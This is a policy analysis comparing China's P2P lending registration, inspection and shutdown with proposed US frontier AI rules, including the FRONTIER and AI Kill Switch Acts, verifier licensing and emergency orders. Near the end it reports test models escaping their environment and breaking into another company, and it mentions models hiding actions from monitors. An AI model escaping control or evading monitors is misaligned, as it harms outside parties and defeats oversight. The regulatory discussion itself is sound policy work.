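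The bill defines an acceptable level of catastrophic risk as one that a model's expected benefits outweigh, but it gives no scale for weighing the two. Suppose a model would speed up medical research but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone carry out an attack that killed 100 people. Two careful officials could disagree about whether its safeguards were good enough, and so about whether an organisation that accepted them deserved a licence. An under secretary who feared blame would have a strong reason to ask the applicant for a better plan.

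The bill also sets no date by which the department must license the first assessor. It gives the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the largest developers don't have to hire an assessor until a year after the first suitable one is licensed. If the department never licensed anyone, that duty would never begin. Official hesitation in China left firms waiting, whereas under the bill it would let developers carry on without this form of assessment, although they would still need yearly audits and published safety frameworks. The requirement that assessors refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours would also have no effect, because there would be no assessors.

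The July text deals better with blame for the assessors themselves. An assessor would normally lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. It could keep the licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rewards honest warnings, though it may also encourage assessors to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

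### Unpublished criteria and changing ones

The voluntary federal process for releasing models has a different fault from the Chinese registration system. In autumn 2026, an American developer could not read the framework that officials had completed in August and could learn what they wanted only by talking to them. Shanghai platforms could at least read the 168 points, though more would follow.

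Unpublished criteria also make changes hard to detect. When the Chinese authorities replaced one checklist with another, platforms could at least complain about the difference. American officials could ask more of one developer in October than they had asked of another in July without either developer knowing.

Officials have good reason to keep part of the process secret. If they published the questions in a test of hacking ability, a developer could train its model to do badly on them, and criminals might learn something useful. But officials could still publish which abilities they test, what result leads to a delay and how long they have to decide, just as an examining board publishes its syllabus, pass mark and results date while keeping its questions secret.

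The secrecy is less damaging with so few frontier developers than it would have been in China, because officials can brief five companies in person but could not have briefed 2,500 platforms. However, the small number also makes it easier for those five companies to know more than a competitor outside the group.

### Designing a register or licence that officials will use

A government that only wants to know who is training frontier models should treat a developer as registered once it files. Officials can check the information afterwards and fine the developer if the information is false. If the government wants to judge whether a model is safe, it should create a licence openly, with published conditions and a right to appeal. The Chinese authorities did neither, and made platforms meet conditions that were not in the law on registration.

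A licensing system also needs a rule for when officials miss their deadline. If the application is for a minor update to an approved model, the developer could release it without approval. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but the regulator could be required to explain the delay in writing and let a court review it. The time limit should start when the developer submits a complete application. The Chinese limit failed because it started only when officials chose to accept one.

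The emergency powers in the July FRONTIER Act already use a similar approach. Representative Trahan's office explains that an order restricting a model must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary makes a new finding. The restriction therefore lapses if officials do not act, whereas inaction by Chinese officials left the platforms waiting for registration.

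Fear of blame is harder to remove by law. The MONITOR Act would require approval for each release, so a regulator might have to approve 20 models in a year. If each had a one-in-fifty chance of contributing to a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident would be about a third, the same as for the official with 20 carefully inspected platforms. Congress could tell the regulator in advance what level of risk it accepts, and require any later inquiry to judge the decision on the evidence available at the time. It could also have a panel decide, so that no single official takes the blame. These measures wouldn't stop public criticism after a disaster, but they would give an honest official a defence.

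The regulator should also try the procedure on a few developers before applying it to all of them. A trial would show how long the tests take and whether any step depends on a later one, as happened with custody contracts in China. The Chinese authorities planned a trial for P2P platforms only after the deadline for the entire industry had passed. With AI services, they cleared a small first group within weeks and hundreds more in the following year.

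## Who was to enforce the rules

Local financial offices had to register and supervise China's P2P platforms. They usually had a few dozen staff, who also handled many other kinds of local finance. The offices answered to city and provincial governments, many of which had encouraged the industry. The national banking regulator had far more staff and expertise but had handed most of this work to the local offices.

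### How the authorities divided the work

Under the Interim Measures of August 2016, the CBRC wrote the rules on how platforms could do business. Local financial offices registered the platforms, inspected them and dealt with those that failed. The telecommunications authorities issued permits for websites, and the police investigated fraud. The National Internet Finance Association, an industry body led by a former deputy governor of the central bank, set standards for its members and checked whether they complied.

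No regulator seems to have wanted the job of regulating P2P lending. In Caixin Global's *A Run on Peer-to-Peer Platforms Shouldn't Be Possible* (2018), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, recalls that a senior central official told him in 2015 that P2P lending was a hot potato. Only two or three people at the CBRC, the banking regulator, worked full time on how to regulate thousands of platforms. Caixin Global's *P2P Crisis Highlights Need for Regulatory Rethink, Advisers Say* (2019) quotes Wang Guangxian, a senior judicial official in Shanghai, as saying that the central regulators, the police and local inspectors each looked after their own area, but that "no one's in charge" of the system itself.

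Former regulators told Reuters, in a 2019 report republished by Asian Legal Business, that the central authorities were already overstretched and so had passed supervision to the provinces. Local finance bureaus then passed the work down to district bureaus, some of which had no staff. The economist Guo Feng had warned against this in *Regulation of P2P Lending* (Guo, 2016), published in the same month as the Interim Measures. He argued that the lower the level of government in charge, the more of a platform's victims would live outside its territory, and the less its officials would care about risk.

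*The Fall of Online P2P Lending in China* (Huang and Wang, 2021) criticises this division between central and local authorities and says that the industry's disappearance was not really due to business failure. The criticism of the division is persuasive, but guarantees with no capital behind them would have endangered many platforms under any regulator.

### A few dozen officials for hundreds of platforms

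Guo counted 454 platforms in Shanghai in April 2016. At the end of that year, the local finance bureau had between 16 and 39 staff, according to a central banker's study cited in the Asian Legal Business report, while the national banking regulator's Shanghai branch had about 300. Even if everyone at the bureau had worked only on P2P lending, each person would have had to supervise 12 to 28 platforms.

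Few officials could have worked only on P2P lending. Chen Daofu (2016), writing for a research centre of China's central government, describes a finance office in Guangzhou with 41 staff, only a fifth of whom had ever worked in finance. Three of them supervised 52 small-loan companies. The equivalent of one and a half people supervised 76 loan-guarantee companies, whose quarterly figures the office struggled to process.

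Platforms had to submit monthly, quarterly and annual accounts. For 454 platforms, that is about 7,700 sets a year, or 30 every working day. "There was no time to do the analysis", a former banking regulator told Reuters. In Hebei, the province around Beijing, the platform Fincera said it had sent the finance bureau 200 reports and requests and received no reply. Officials who cannot review a platform's accounts have even more reason to fear approving it.

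### Cities gained from platforms whose lenders lived elsewhere

A platform brought jobs, office rents and taxes to the city where it had its headquarters, but it could take savings from anywhere in China. According to Guo, only 34.5 per cent of the lenders and 4.9 per cent of the borrowers on Niwodai, a platform based in Shanghai, lived in the city. If Niwodai had failed and its lenders had all lost the same amount, people outside Shanghai would have borne about 65 per cent of the losses. A Shanghai inspector checking that the borrowers existed would have had to look for 95 per cent of them elsewhere.

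Many provinces promoted the industry. Guo found that 15 provincial governments mentioned internet finance in their annual work reports for 2015, and all but two wrote mainly about encouraging it. By 2016, half of the 12 provinces that mentioned it wrote about regulating it or proceeding carefully. But in January 2016, a month after the Ezubao fraud collapsed, Jiangxi province was still offering RMB 500,000 to any local internet finance company that listed its shares on a national market for small firms.

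Some local governments also borrowed through the platforms. Chorzempa visited a platform backed by a local government, and its staff openly told him that it financed official projects that banks had refused to fund. The firm guaranteeing its loans was supposed to be independent, but it shared the platform's government-owned offices. Officials who closed this platform would have cut off money for their own projects.

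This conflict of interest was only partial, because a third of Niwodai's lenders lived in Shanghai and angry lenders from elsewhere could travel there to protest. Local governments therefore had some reason to prevent failures, but less than a national regulator would have had. Guo wanted national standards enforced equally strictly everywhere, and Chorzempa wanted central supervision of at least the largest platforms.

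### Whether being close to the regulator helped

The best argument for local supervision is that officials nearby can visit a platform and hear what people say about it. Chen, Hu and Zhang (2023), in *Monitoring Fintech Firms*, tested this with data on 5,984 platforms from 2007 to 2019. They recorded whether each platform closed in each year it was open, giving 18,044 observations. They used an online map to measure the driving distance from the city's financial office to each platform, which averaged 18 kilometres. Their comparison accounted for province, year, registered capital and several other differences.

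Platforms farther from the regulator closed more often, but the effect was small. The main estimate implies that doubling the driving distance raised the odds of closing in a given year by about 5 per cent. On average, 26.6 per cent of platforms closed each year. If a platform 18 kilometres away faced that risk, one 36 kilometres away would have faced a risk of about 27.5 per cent. The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, with the likelihood of collapse rising 10.2 per cent for every 10 per cent of extra distance. This looks like an arithmetic error, because the same estimate implies a rise in the odds of only about 0.7 per cent.

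Even this small effect might not come from supervision, since an owner planning a fraud may choose an office far from the regulator. Chen, Hu and Zhang therefore studied a change in distance that platforms did not choose. In October 2016 the Hangzhou government, including its financial office, moved 6 kilometres. The odds of closing nearly tripled for platforms that ended up farther away, compared with other platforms, while those that ended up closer showed no significant change.

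A slightly longer drive could not plausibly cause a near-tripling. The increase also appeared only from 2018, when platforms were failing across the country. Most of the comparison platforms were in other cities, so the estimate may partly reflect a worse crisis in Hangzhou.

In another test, a platform's odds of closing fell by about 14 per cent in the full sample when a new underground station opened within a kilometre of it. That could be because inspectors visited more often, but a station also helps a platform recruit staff and meet customers.

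Other results fit the supervision explanation better. Distance mattered less in provinces that spent more on financial supervision per platform, and it mattered less after the 2016 rules made local offices clearly responsible. Among platforms that closed, those farther from the regulator were more likely to have involved fraud and less likely to have wound down in an orderly way. Visits by officials probably did some good, but four-fifths of the platforms in the sample closed, and being closer to the regulator would have saved few of them.

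Local politics may also have affected when platforms failed. *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms* (He and Li, 2020) found that the owners of failing platforms were much less likely to abscond in the run-up to major political events. After the events, failing platforms were more likely to go bankrupt or have their owners abscond. The pattern was stronger for platforms with political connections and in provinces whose officials had close ties to the central government. The paper attributes it to officials' political incentives. If officials kept weak platforms open until an event had passed, savers would have kept putting money into them. The pattern could also arise if owners found it harder to flee while the police were on alert.

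### The 108 questions of August 2018

After the registration deadline passed in June 2018, the national authorities replaced the cities' different checklists with a single list of 108 questions. Inspectors had to find out, for example, whether a platform had raised money for its own use, offered implicit guarantees or made illegal loans to its controlling shareholders (Bloomberg, 2018). This was an improvement because a platform could no longer benefit from choosing a lenient city.

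Beijing's financial bureau was the first to order platforms to inspect themselves, and gave them until 15 October to report their own problems, according to Caixin Global's *Peer-to-Peer Lenders in Beijing Ordered to Uncover Own Problems* (2018). The law firm Han Kun says in a 2018 commentary on the 108 questions that executives, association heads and officials each had to sign the report on their own round of checks. Even a platform that passed all three rounds would have to operate under observation for a while before it could apply for registration.

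The associations were weak inspectors. Guo found that platforms tended to use the associations set up by governments to look trustworthy, while those set up by the industry could not punish members who broke their promises. CreditEase chaired the Beijing association, and the platform PPmoney chaired the one in Guangdong, so platforms would have led the bodies that inspected them.

About 1,600 platforms were operating in August 2018, according to Chorzempa. Officials therefore had to check about 173,000 answers by the end of December, or about 1,800 every working day. The more carefully they checked, the more inspectors they needed. This table is based on 95 working days of eight hours.

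| Time spent on each question | Time for one platform | Inspectors for a city with 200 platforms | Inspectors for all 1,600 platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.4 days | 7 | 57 |
| 4 hours | 54 days | 114 | 909 |

An inspector can confirm in fifteen minutes that a platform has a contract with a bank, but needs longer to discover whether a borrower is a shell company controlled by the platform's owner, which was one of the things inspectors had to look for. A city office with 39 staff could have done checks this short, but it would have had to rely heavily on what the platforms reported about themselves.

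### Banks as private gatekeepers

The authorities also relied on the banks that held lenders' money. Platforms needed a custody contract with a bank, so banks could decide which platforms stayed in business. Under the 108 questions, platforms had to put every payment through the bank's system and could not first collect the money in their own accounts. According to Han Kun, some platforms had advertised bank custody without fully using it.

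A bank's interests differed from a regulator's. A large bank had good reason to refuse even a sound small platform, because it would earn little from the business and savers might blame it if the platform failed. Smaller banks had more to gain from the fees, but they could act as custodians only if their custody systems passed the national test.

The price of custody could also decide whether a platform survived. If a platform earned RMB 3 million a year in fees, a bank charge of RMB 150,000 would take 5 per cent of its income, while a charge of RMB 1.5 million would take half.

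Chen, Hu and Zhang found that platforms with bank custody had about 84 per cent lower odds of closing in a given year. That figure probably overstates how much custody protected them. Banks may have chosen the safest platforms, and many platforms closed before custody became common, so a platform often had to survive several years before it could get a custody contract.

Another limit of custody was that the bank could see only where the money went. If a saver lent RMB 1,000 to a shopkeeper, the bank could confirm that the money had reached the shopkeeper's account. It could not tell whether the shopkeeper would repay, or whether the account really belonged to a friend of the platform's owner.

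### Who would enforce American rules on AI

An American AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect. There are about five frontier developers, so a list of 108 questions would produce only about 540 answers. But some of the questions would be much harder to answer. A team of specialists might spend weeks testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and still disagree about the result.

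CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation centre, has some of the necessary specialists but no legal power to regulate. The Great American AI Act, the draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre until 2029. That would fund about 200 people if each cost $500,000 a year, including computing. It is 3 per cent of the minimum a developer must spend on AI in an average year to qualify for the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

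The July text of the FRONTIER Act gave the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, a post it created in one line of its definitions, and did not mention CAISI. The text authorised no budget for the office and gave it no special hiring powers, although the earlier draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than normal civil service salaries. Within 180 days, the under secretary would have to find staff and write rules on safety frameworks, on the licensing of verification organisations and on which changes to a model require a new report.

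This is worryingly similar to the situation at the CBRC, where two or three officials wrote the rules for thousands of platforms. However, Congress often funds agencies through separate spending laws, so the office might still get money. Representative Trahan has also revised the bill since then. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that officials and companies can share reliable tests.

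The July text makes it clearer who is in charge. Only the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so federal agencies could not each assume that another would act. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and could sue over violations.

Giving the states that role also reduces the conflict of interest seen in China. California gains jobs and taxes from AI developers, but New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover companies based mainly in California. Officials in those two states have more reason to protect residents than the companies. The federal government has a greater conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department's job includes promoting American business, and part of the harm from an American model could fall on people abroad.

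### Companies that choose and pay their own examiners

Under the July text, each of the largest developers would choose and pay an independent verification organisation to assess its safety measures. This arrangement could make verifiers too lenient with their clients. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year and three verifiers share the work. A verifier with two clients would lose half its income if one of them left after a harsh report.

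King thinks competition would improve verifiers' work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But a developer might also prefer a verifier that asks easy questions. The bill has some protection against this. Every six months, the verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress it. The Commerce Department would set rules on independence and could take away a verifier's licence. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

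These measures work better against a verifier that hides its findings than against one that did not look very hard. If there were only three verifiers, officials might also hesitate to ban one, because its clients would have few others to turn to. A simple improvement would be for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. Developers would still pay for verification, but they could not reward a lenient verifier.

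Audits raise a similar problem. An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, while a verifier would also judge whether the promise was good enough. If a developer commits in its framework to testing a model's hacking ability for 100 hours, an auditor would confirm that the testing took place, and a verifier would also ask whether 100 hours was enough to reveal the danger.

The six companies that signed the White House accord at the end of September 2026 have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which is very little time to find people who understand frontier models. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, writes that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Companies that cannot hire one of these groups may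 turn to general auditors, who can check records but not models. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, which allows more time to train auditors but means that companies that ignore the accord can go unaudited for longer.

### What an examiner with access could establish

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Suppose a developer reports that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, and an examiner with access to the developer's records and models checks the claim.

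The examiner might agree, but only because the models are not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because the company's safeguards would prevent it. A regulator that read only the conclusion, "low risk", would miss that a more capable model could become dangerous even if the company kept every safeguard in place.

Confidential material could also change the examiner's view. According to the Office of Representative Trahan, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their published reports to protect trade secrets or security, but verifiers would see the full versions. If the redacted passages described failures in the company's monitoring, someone who read only the public version would be too optimistic.

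But access alone would not show that the models were safe. A Chinese inspector with enough time could have traced a platform's money and found out whether it was missing, but an AI examiner could see everything a developer had done and still not be sure what its models would do. Hadfield writes in the Washington Examiner that testers can learn a great deal about a model but cannot yet say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

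### The case for private verifiers

Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of independent verification organisations, cites this lack of tests in reply to people who would rather just give CAISI more money. She argues that someone has to invent the tests and reinvent them as models improve. Tens of billions of dollars go into building AI and very little into checking it. If the law guaranteed verifiers paying clients, investors would fund them and talented people would join them. King expects the recruits to include former AI company engineers and insurance industry experts.

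This is a strong argument for using private experts. The government would struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and China's experience shows what happens when officials must supervise a business they lack the time and training to understand. But the argument does not justify letting developers choose their own verifiers, since a verifier assigned by the government can be just as expert.

Even with private verifiers, the government would still need its own experts. The CBRC passed supervision to local offices but could not check how well they did it. If the Commerce Department licensed verifiers but could not judge their work, it would repeat that mistake. The draft SAFE AI Act would avoid this by putting government evaluators inside the companies, but then the government would have to recruit all the specialists itself.

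A smaller government team could check the verifiers instead. If five developers were each assessed twice a year, CAISI could choose two of the ten assessments and repeat their most important tests. Verifiers would then have good reason to test thoroughly, even when the developer was paying them. An American agency could do this for a handful of developers, though Chinese officials could not have rechecked a fifth of 1,600 platforms in such detail.

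## The 2018 failures and the closure of the industry

Chen, Deakin and colleagues cite a count of 243 P2P platforms that failed between June and August 2018, around the June registration deadline. Lenders protested in the streets during those months. In September, the industry tracker First Online Lending recorded 41 new problem platforms, 69 per cent fewer than in August, according to Huanqiu's *9月份网贷行业企稳迹象明显 新发生问题平台数量环比降70%* (2018). That implies about 133 in August.

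Caixin's *Fintech Focus* (2018) gives 1,883 platforms in operation at the end of March. China Banking News reported 1,082 at the end of December, using figures from a different tracker.

More platforms failed in 2016 than in 2018, but the 2018 failures were far larger. The yearly figures below are the differences between successive running totals that Chen, Kavuri and Milne reproduce.

| Year | New failed or problem platforms | Lenders affected | Unpaid loans (RMB) | Average per platform (RMB) |
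|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,291 | 209,000 | 10.0 billion | 8 million |
| 2016 | 1,721 | 182,000 | 9.8 billion | 6 million |
| 2017 | 722 | 122,000 | 6.7 billion | 9 million |
| 2018 | 1,288 | 1,578,000 | 143.4 billion | 111 million |

Platforms that failed in 2018 had, on average, about twelve times as much in unpaid loans as those that failed in 2017. Earlier failures had mostly removed small firms, but the 2018 failures included platforms that many people had trusted with their savings.

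### Why so many platforms failed at once

The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. In November 2020 Liu Fushou of the CBIRC said that the number of P2P borrowers had fallen for 28 months in a row, so the decline began around July 2018. But First Online Lending's figures show outstanding loans falling from about March. Officials also did not shut platforms that missed the deadline. *Curbs vowed for peer-to-peer lending risks* (Cai, 2018) reported that in early August they were still saying that platforms that followed the rules could keep operating while they registered. The missed deadline probably hurt platforms by alarming lenders, who could see that no platform had official approval.

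The inspections before the deadline also exposed frauds, which gave lenders another reason to leave. It is hard to tell how much of the panic this explains, because the panic itself probably exposed some Ponzi schemes that summer by cutting off the new money they needed.

An honest platform can also fail if many investors stop lending at the same time. Suppose a platform owes investors RMB 30 million this month and expects RMB 10 million from borrowers and RMB 20 million from new investors. If the new money falls by 73 per cent, as the number of investors did at smaller platforms, the platform has RMB 15.4 million and can pay only about half of what it owes, even though every borrower has paid on time.

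Tighter credit is a weaker explanation. Chinese regulators were trying to reduce debt across the economy, and borrowers who had planned to repay one loan with another might have found no one willing to lend. But borrowers rejected by banks may also turn to P2P platforms. Xu, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Research on the Development of China's Peer-to-Peer Online Lending Industry*, simulated the industry and found that tight monetary policy helped it grow in the short run. That result depends on the model's assumptions. Still, credit conditions usually change slowly, so they don't easily explain why new failures fell by more than two-thirds between August and September.

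Some borrowers may have stopped paying because they expected their platform to close. Suppose a borrower owes RMB 112,000, would have to pay another RMB 20,000 if the platform survived and sued, and would expect to pay nothing if it closed. Not paying is cheaper on average than repaying once the chance of closure exceeds about 15 per cent. Each default also makes closure more likely, which gives other borrowers a reason to stop paying.

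Deliberate default by borrowers clearly worried officials. In September 2019 they ordered platforms to share borrowers' records with credit bureaus, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Screws on P2P Debt Dodgers* (2019). The central bank had launched an agency to pool such records the year before, but platforms had been slow to join. Regulators also encouraged banks and insurers to charge "dishonest" P2P borrowers more, according to Guo's *China to Include P2P Lending Platforms in Credit Reporting Systems* (2019). These measures don't show how common deliberate default was.

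Lenders' withdrawals best explain the speed of the collapse, because they could bring down sound and fraudulent platforms alike within weeks. The missed deadline and the exposed frauds probably set off the withdrawals, and borrowers who held back payments made them worse. No available evidence shows how many of the failures were due to each cause.

### What the study of the deadline can show

Li and colleagues compared the 30 largest platforms with the rest, using 21,684 weekly observations. They ranked the platforms by how much each lent in autumn 2017, before officials announced the deadline.

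The number of borrowers fell by 46 per cent at smaller platforms and 21 per cent at the top 30. As with investors, the percentage loss at the large platforms was roughly half that at the smaller ones. These percentages come from a regression on logarithms. For investors at smaller platforms, the coefficient was −1.31, and e^−1.31 is about 0.27, so roughly 27 per cent of them remained. The conversion is approximate because the researchers added one to each figure before taking its logarithm.

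The advantage of size was at best weak for platforms ranked 31 to 60, and the study found none for those ranked 61 to 90. Experienced investors favoured the top 30 more strongly than new ones did. These results fit the researchers' explanation that investors expected the government to rescue the very largest platforms. If investors had simply thought larger platforms were better run, the platform ranked 40th should also have kept more investors than the one ranked 80th.

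The study cannot show that the deadline caused the panic. Every platform faced the deadline, so there was no unaffected group to compare against, and the before-and-after figures would also reflect anything else that changed in July 2018. The study also measured how many customers left, not how many platforms failed. Its results are good evidence of where frightened investors kept their money, but much weaker evidence of why they panicked.

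### How officials moved from repair to closure

The policy change took about four months. Bloomberg News' *China Is Said to Start Fresh Round of Checks on P2P Lenders* (2018) reports that the order of 13 August 2018, which began a new round of checks, also mentioned guiding some firms out of the business. That month the CBIRC told China's four big managers of bad bank debt to help with the failing platforms. Reports differed on whether they were to buy the platforms' bad loans or only value them and help sell them.

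On 19 December 2018 the office running the clean-up issued guidance known as Document 175, which made leaving the industry the normal outcome for platforms. Officials were to sort them into categories and carry out "targeted bomb disposal", in China Banking News's translation. Officials also had to prevent "large-scale mass incidents", the official term for protests.

Platforms had few other businesses to move into. To become a small-loan company in Shanghai, a platform needed more than RMB 200 million in registered capital, according to Caixin's *China To Push Most Peer-to-Peer Lenders Out of the Industry* (2019). Platforms could also become loan facilitators, which find borrowers for banks, but a former secretary of Beijing's industry association expected only a few to succeed.

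Shandong, Henan and Chongqing, like Hunan, banned the business entirely, though they had few platforms to begin with. Even firms that hoped to stay had to shrink. Dianrong, once known as China's LendingClub, closed about two-thirds of its branches and planned to lay off as many as 2,000 people. According to TechNode, its co-founder Guo Yuhang wrote to employees, "It was because we were told not to grow."

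An internal notice of September 2019, *关于印发〈网络借贷风险事件应急处置预案〉的通知*, shows how closely officials connected platform failures with public order. Its stated purpose was to create a good environment for the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic. The emergency plan it issued, which the State Council approved, made the head of each local government responsible for handling failures there. Depending on the risk, officials could have a platform rescue itself, negotiate or merge with another firm. A local leader who let a platform keep operating now risked personal blame if it failed during the celebrations.

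By late October, CBIRC vice-chairman Zhu Shumin was saying that the risks had fundamentally improved. He announced that regulators planned to turn the surviving platforms into small-loan companies (Caixin, *China’s Regulators See a Microlending Future for Troubled P2P Industry*, 2019). Only 427 platforms were left at the end of that month.

The plan appeared in November as Document 83. A platform had to clear its existing loans within a year before it could convert. East & Partners' *China’s P2P lending industry must close within two years* (2019), citing Reuters, says that platforms with more than RMB 5 billion in longer loans could take up to two years. Platforms with serious credit risks could not convert, and those that did convert had to keep their leverage ratio below 5, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. If that limited lending to five times a company's capital, a company with the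 regional minimum of RMB 50 million could lend at most RMB 250 million.

A year was a reasonable time to wind down healthy loans. New P2P loans in September 2018 had an average term of less than ten months, so most would have been cleared within the year if borrowers had paid on schedule. But platforms had to collect from reluctant borrowers while losing the fees from new loans that paid their staff.

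The conversion route then stalled in the same way registration had. Chen, Deakin and colleagues recount that, in April 2020, Caixin Global reported that no former P2P platform had received a small-loan licence unless it or a related company already held one. The head of one platform complained of constant requests for extra documents and no clear timetable. The last P2P platforms closed in November 2020, and by early 2021 a few former platforms had become online small-loan companies or loan facilitators.

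### What happened to lenders and borrowers

After a platform closed, lenders still had claims on its borrowers, but a lender with RMB 1,000 in each of twenty loans could hardly pursue twenty strangers. Repayment therefore depended on the platform's staff and records, or on the police if its owners had committed fraud.

Chen, Deakin and colleagues describe Weidai, a nine-year-old company listed in New York, as one of the leading platforms that imploded. In February 2020 it had about 337,000 outstanding loans totalling RMB 8.58 billion. On 31 May it announced that it would leave the industry within a month (李, 2020, *6家老牌P2P平台宣布退群 网贷行业清退加速*). Lenders had until 6 p.m. on 9 June to sign up to its repayment plan. Weidai promised to publish terms for everyone else later, so lenders had to decide whether to accept the plan before they could see the alternative.

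The closures deprived borrowers of a source of credit. *Consequences of China's 2018 Online Lending Regulation and the Promise of PolicyTech* used data on individuals' credit applications and found that this held back borrowers' economic prospects, as measured by their credit scores and the kinds of lender they turned to. Poorer people and those whom banks served badly suffered most.

These measures are indirect. A lower credit score makes future loans harder to get, but it does not show that someone earned less or closed a business. Some borrowers may also have been better off without another loan. Even so, the finding is important because the people worst affected were those P2P lending was supposed to help.

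The study proposes using AI to predict each borrower's risk and exclude only the riskiest from P2P loans. In its simulations, this limited credit risk while protecting borrowers' opportunities. The approach might have reduced defaults, but it would not have protected lenders from a platform that invented its borrowers.

For a time, Ant, the payments and lending group, filled much of the gap by finding borrowers for regional banks. Chen, Deakin and colleagues report that when political pressure forced Ant to cut back, borrowers moved to platforms that charged more.

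### Whether closing the whole industry was justified

Fraud and mismanagement continued after the first round of inspections. Tuandai collapsed in March 2019 with RMB 14.5 billion outstanding and more than 220,000 investors, and several other leading platforms failed that year. Chen, Deakin and colleagues argue that the platforms were so opaque that officials had little choice but to close them. Sorting Ponzi schemes and unlicensed banks from honest firms would have taken too long and carried too much political risk, and dishonest platforms took more savings with every month of delay.

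This is a strong case for stopping new lending at platforms that officials could not vouch for, but a weaker one for closing every platform. Finance executives in Shenzhen had told the same researchers that a hundred platforms could serve the whole country, and regulators might have been able to inspect that many properly. The trial plan of April 2019 offered a way to do it. For every RMB 100 it lent, a national platform would have set aside RMB 3 for general risks and RMB 6 for lenders' losses, and no one could have lent more than RMB 200,000 through a single platform.

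The RMB 6 would have covered the losses if borrowers had defaulted on 5 per cent of loans. At 20 per cent, the platform would have needed its capital as well. The plan would still have failed if owners had faked their accounts, but it would have given regulators a small group of firms to check. Closing the industry spared officials that work but harmed the sound platforms and the borrowers who depended on them.

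### From encouragement to prohibition

China's leaders praised P2P lending in 2015 and ended it five years later. The study of borrowers calls this a switch from an "all-in" policy to an "all-shutdown" one. TechNode describes the same cycle in other Chinese industries, in which the state encourages rapid growth under loose rules, risks build up, and a crackdown removes most of the firms. It counts mobile payments as an example, but those services kept hundreds of millions of users, so not every state-supported boom ends in prohibition.

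Late regulation helps to explain why officials closed the whole P2P lending industry. By the time they acted, they faced thousands of firms whose contracts they did not understand, and a blanket rule was easier to apply than thousands of separate judgements. Officials' incentives also favoured closing everything. A lawyer in Shenzhen told Chen, Deakin and colleagues in January 2018 that Chinese regulators tended to react after the event and feared liability for anything that went wrong in an experiment. Such officials have reason to leave a popular industry alone while it grows, then close all of it once leaving it alone looks dangerous.

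The American government also changed its treatment of AI abruptly in 2026, going from dismissing security concerns to taking two Anthropic models off the market in June. But the Commerce Department lifted those controls before the end of the month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A similar order against a whole industry would be harder to undo than this one, which concerned one company and a specific fault.

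### How two American bills would stop a model

The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would each let a cabinet secretary stop an AI model. The comparison below uses the U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act, which has since been revised, and its *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
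| When | A catastrophic risk is imminent | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| Warning to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the fault, unless there is no time | None required |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No fixed end |
| Appeal to the department | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours, decision within 5 days |
| Court review | After a final order | Petition within 60 days |
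| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass it in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

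Both bills could fail to cover a serious incident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have needed to find an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Kill Switch Act has lower thresholds and also covers a model that escapes human control or hides its actions from monitors, but it excludes events inside "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the break-in was part of a test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the models reached another company's computers. Congress could settle the question by covering any test that affects outsiders.

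The bills could also conflict. The July FRONTIER text makes its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to the section on those orders. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. If Congress passed both texts unchanged, a developer could argue that the Homeland Security Secretary had no power to stop a model because of such a risk. The FRONTIER text would also prevent the government from using export controls for this purpose, which would give developers a clearer procedure than they had in June.

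### How soon a court could intervene

Suppose the Commerce Secretary serves a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, where the government must show adequate evidence for the order. The order lapses by 15 April unless a final order replaces it. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only a constitutional challenge. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, the developer could lose six weeks of business without any court deciding whether the order was justified.

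A final order could go to a federal court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The model would normally stay off the market in the meantime. This protects the public if the danger is real, but the delay could be expensive for a developer that turned out to be right.

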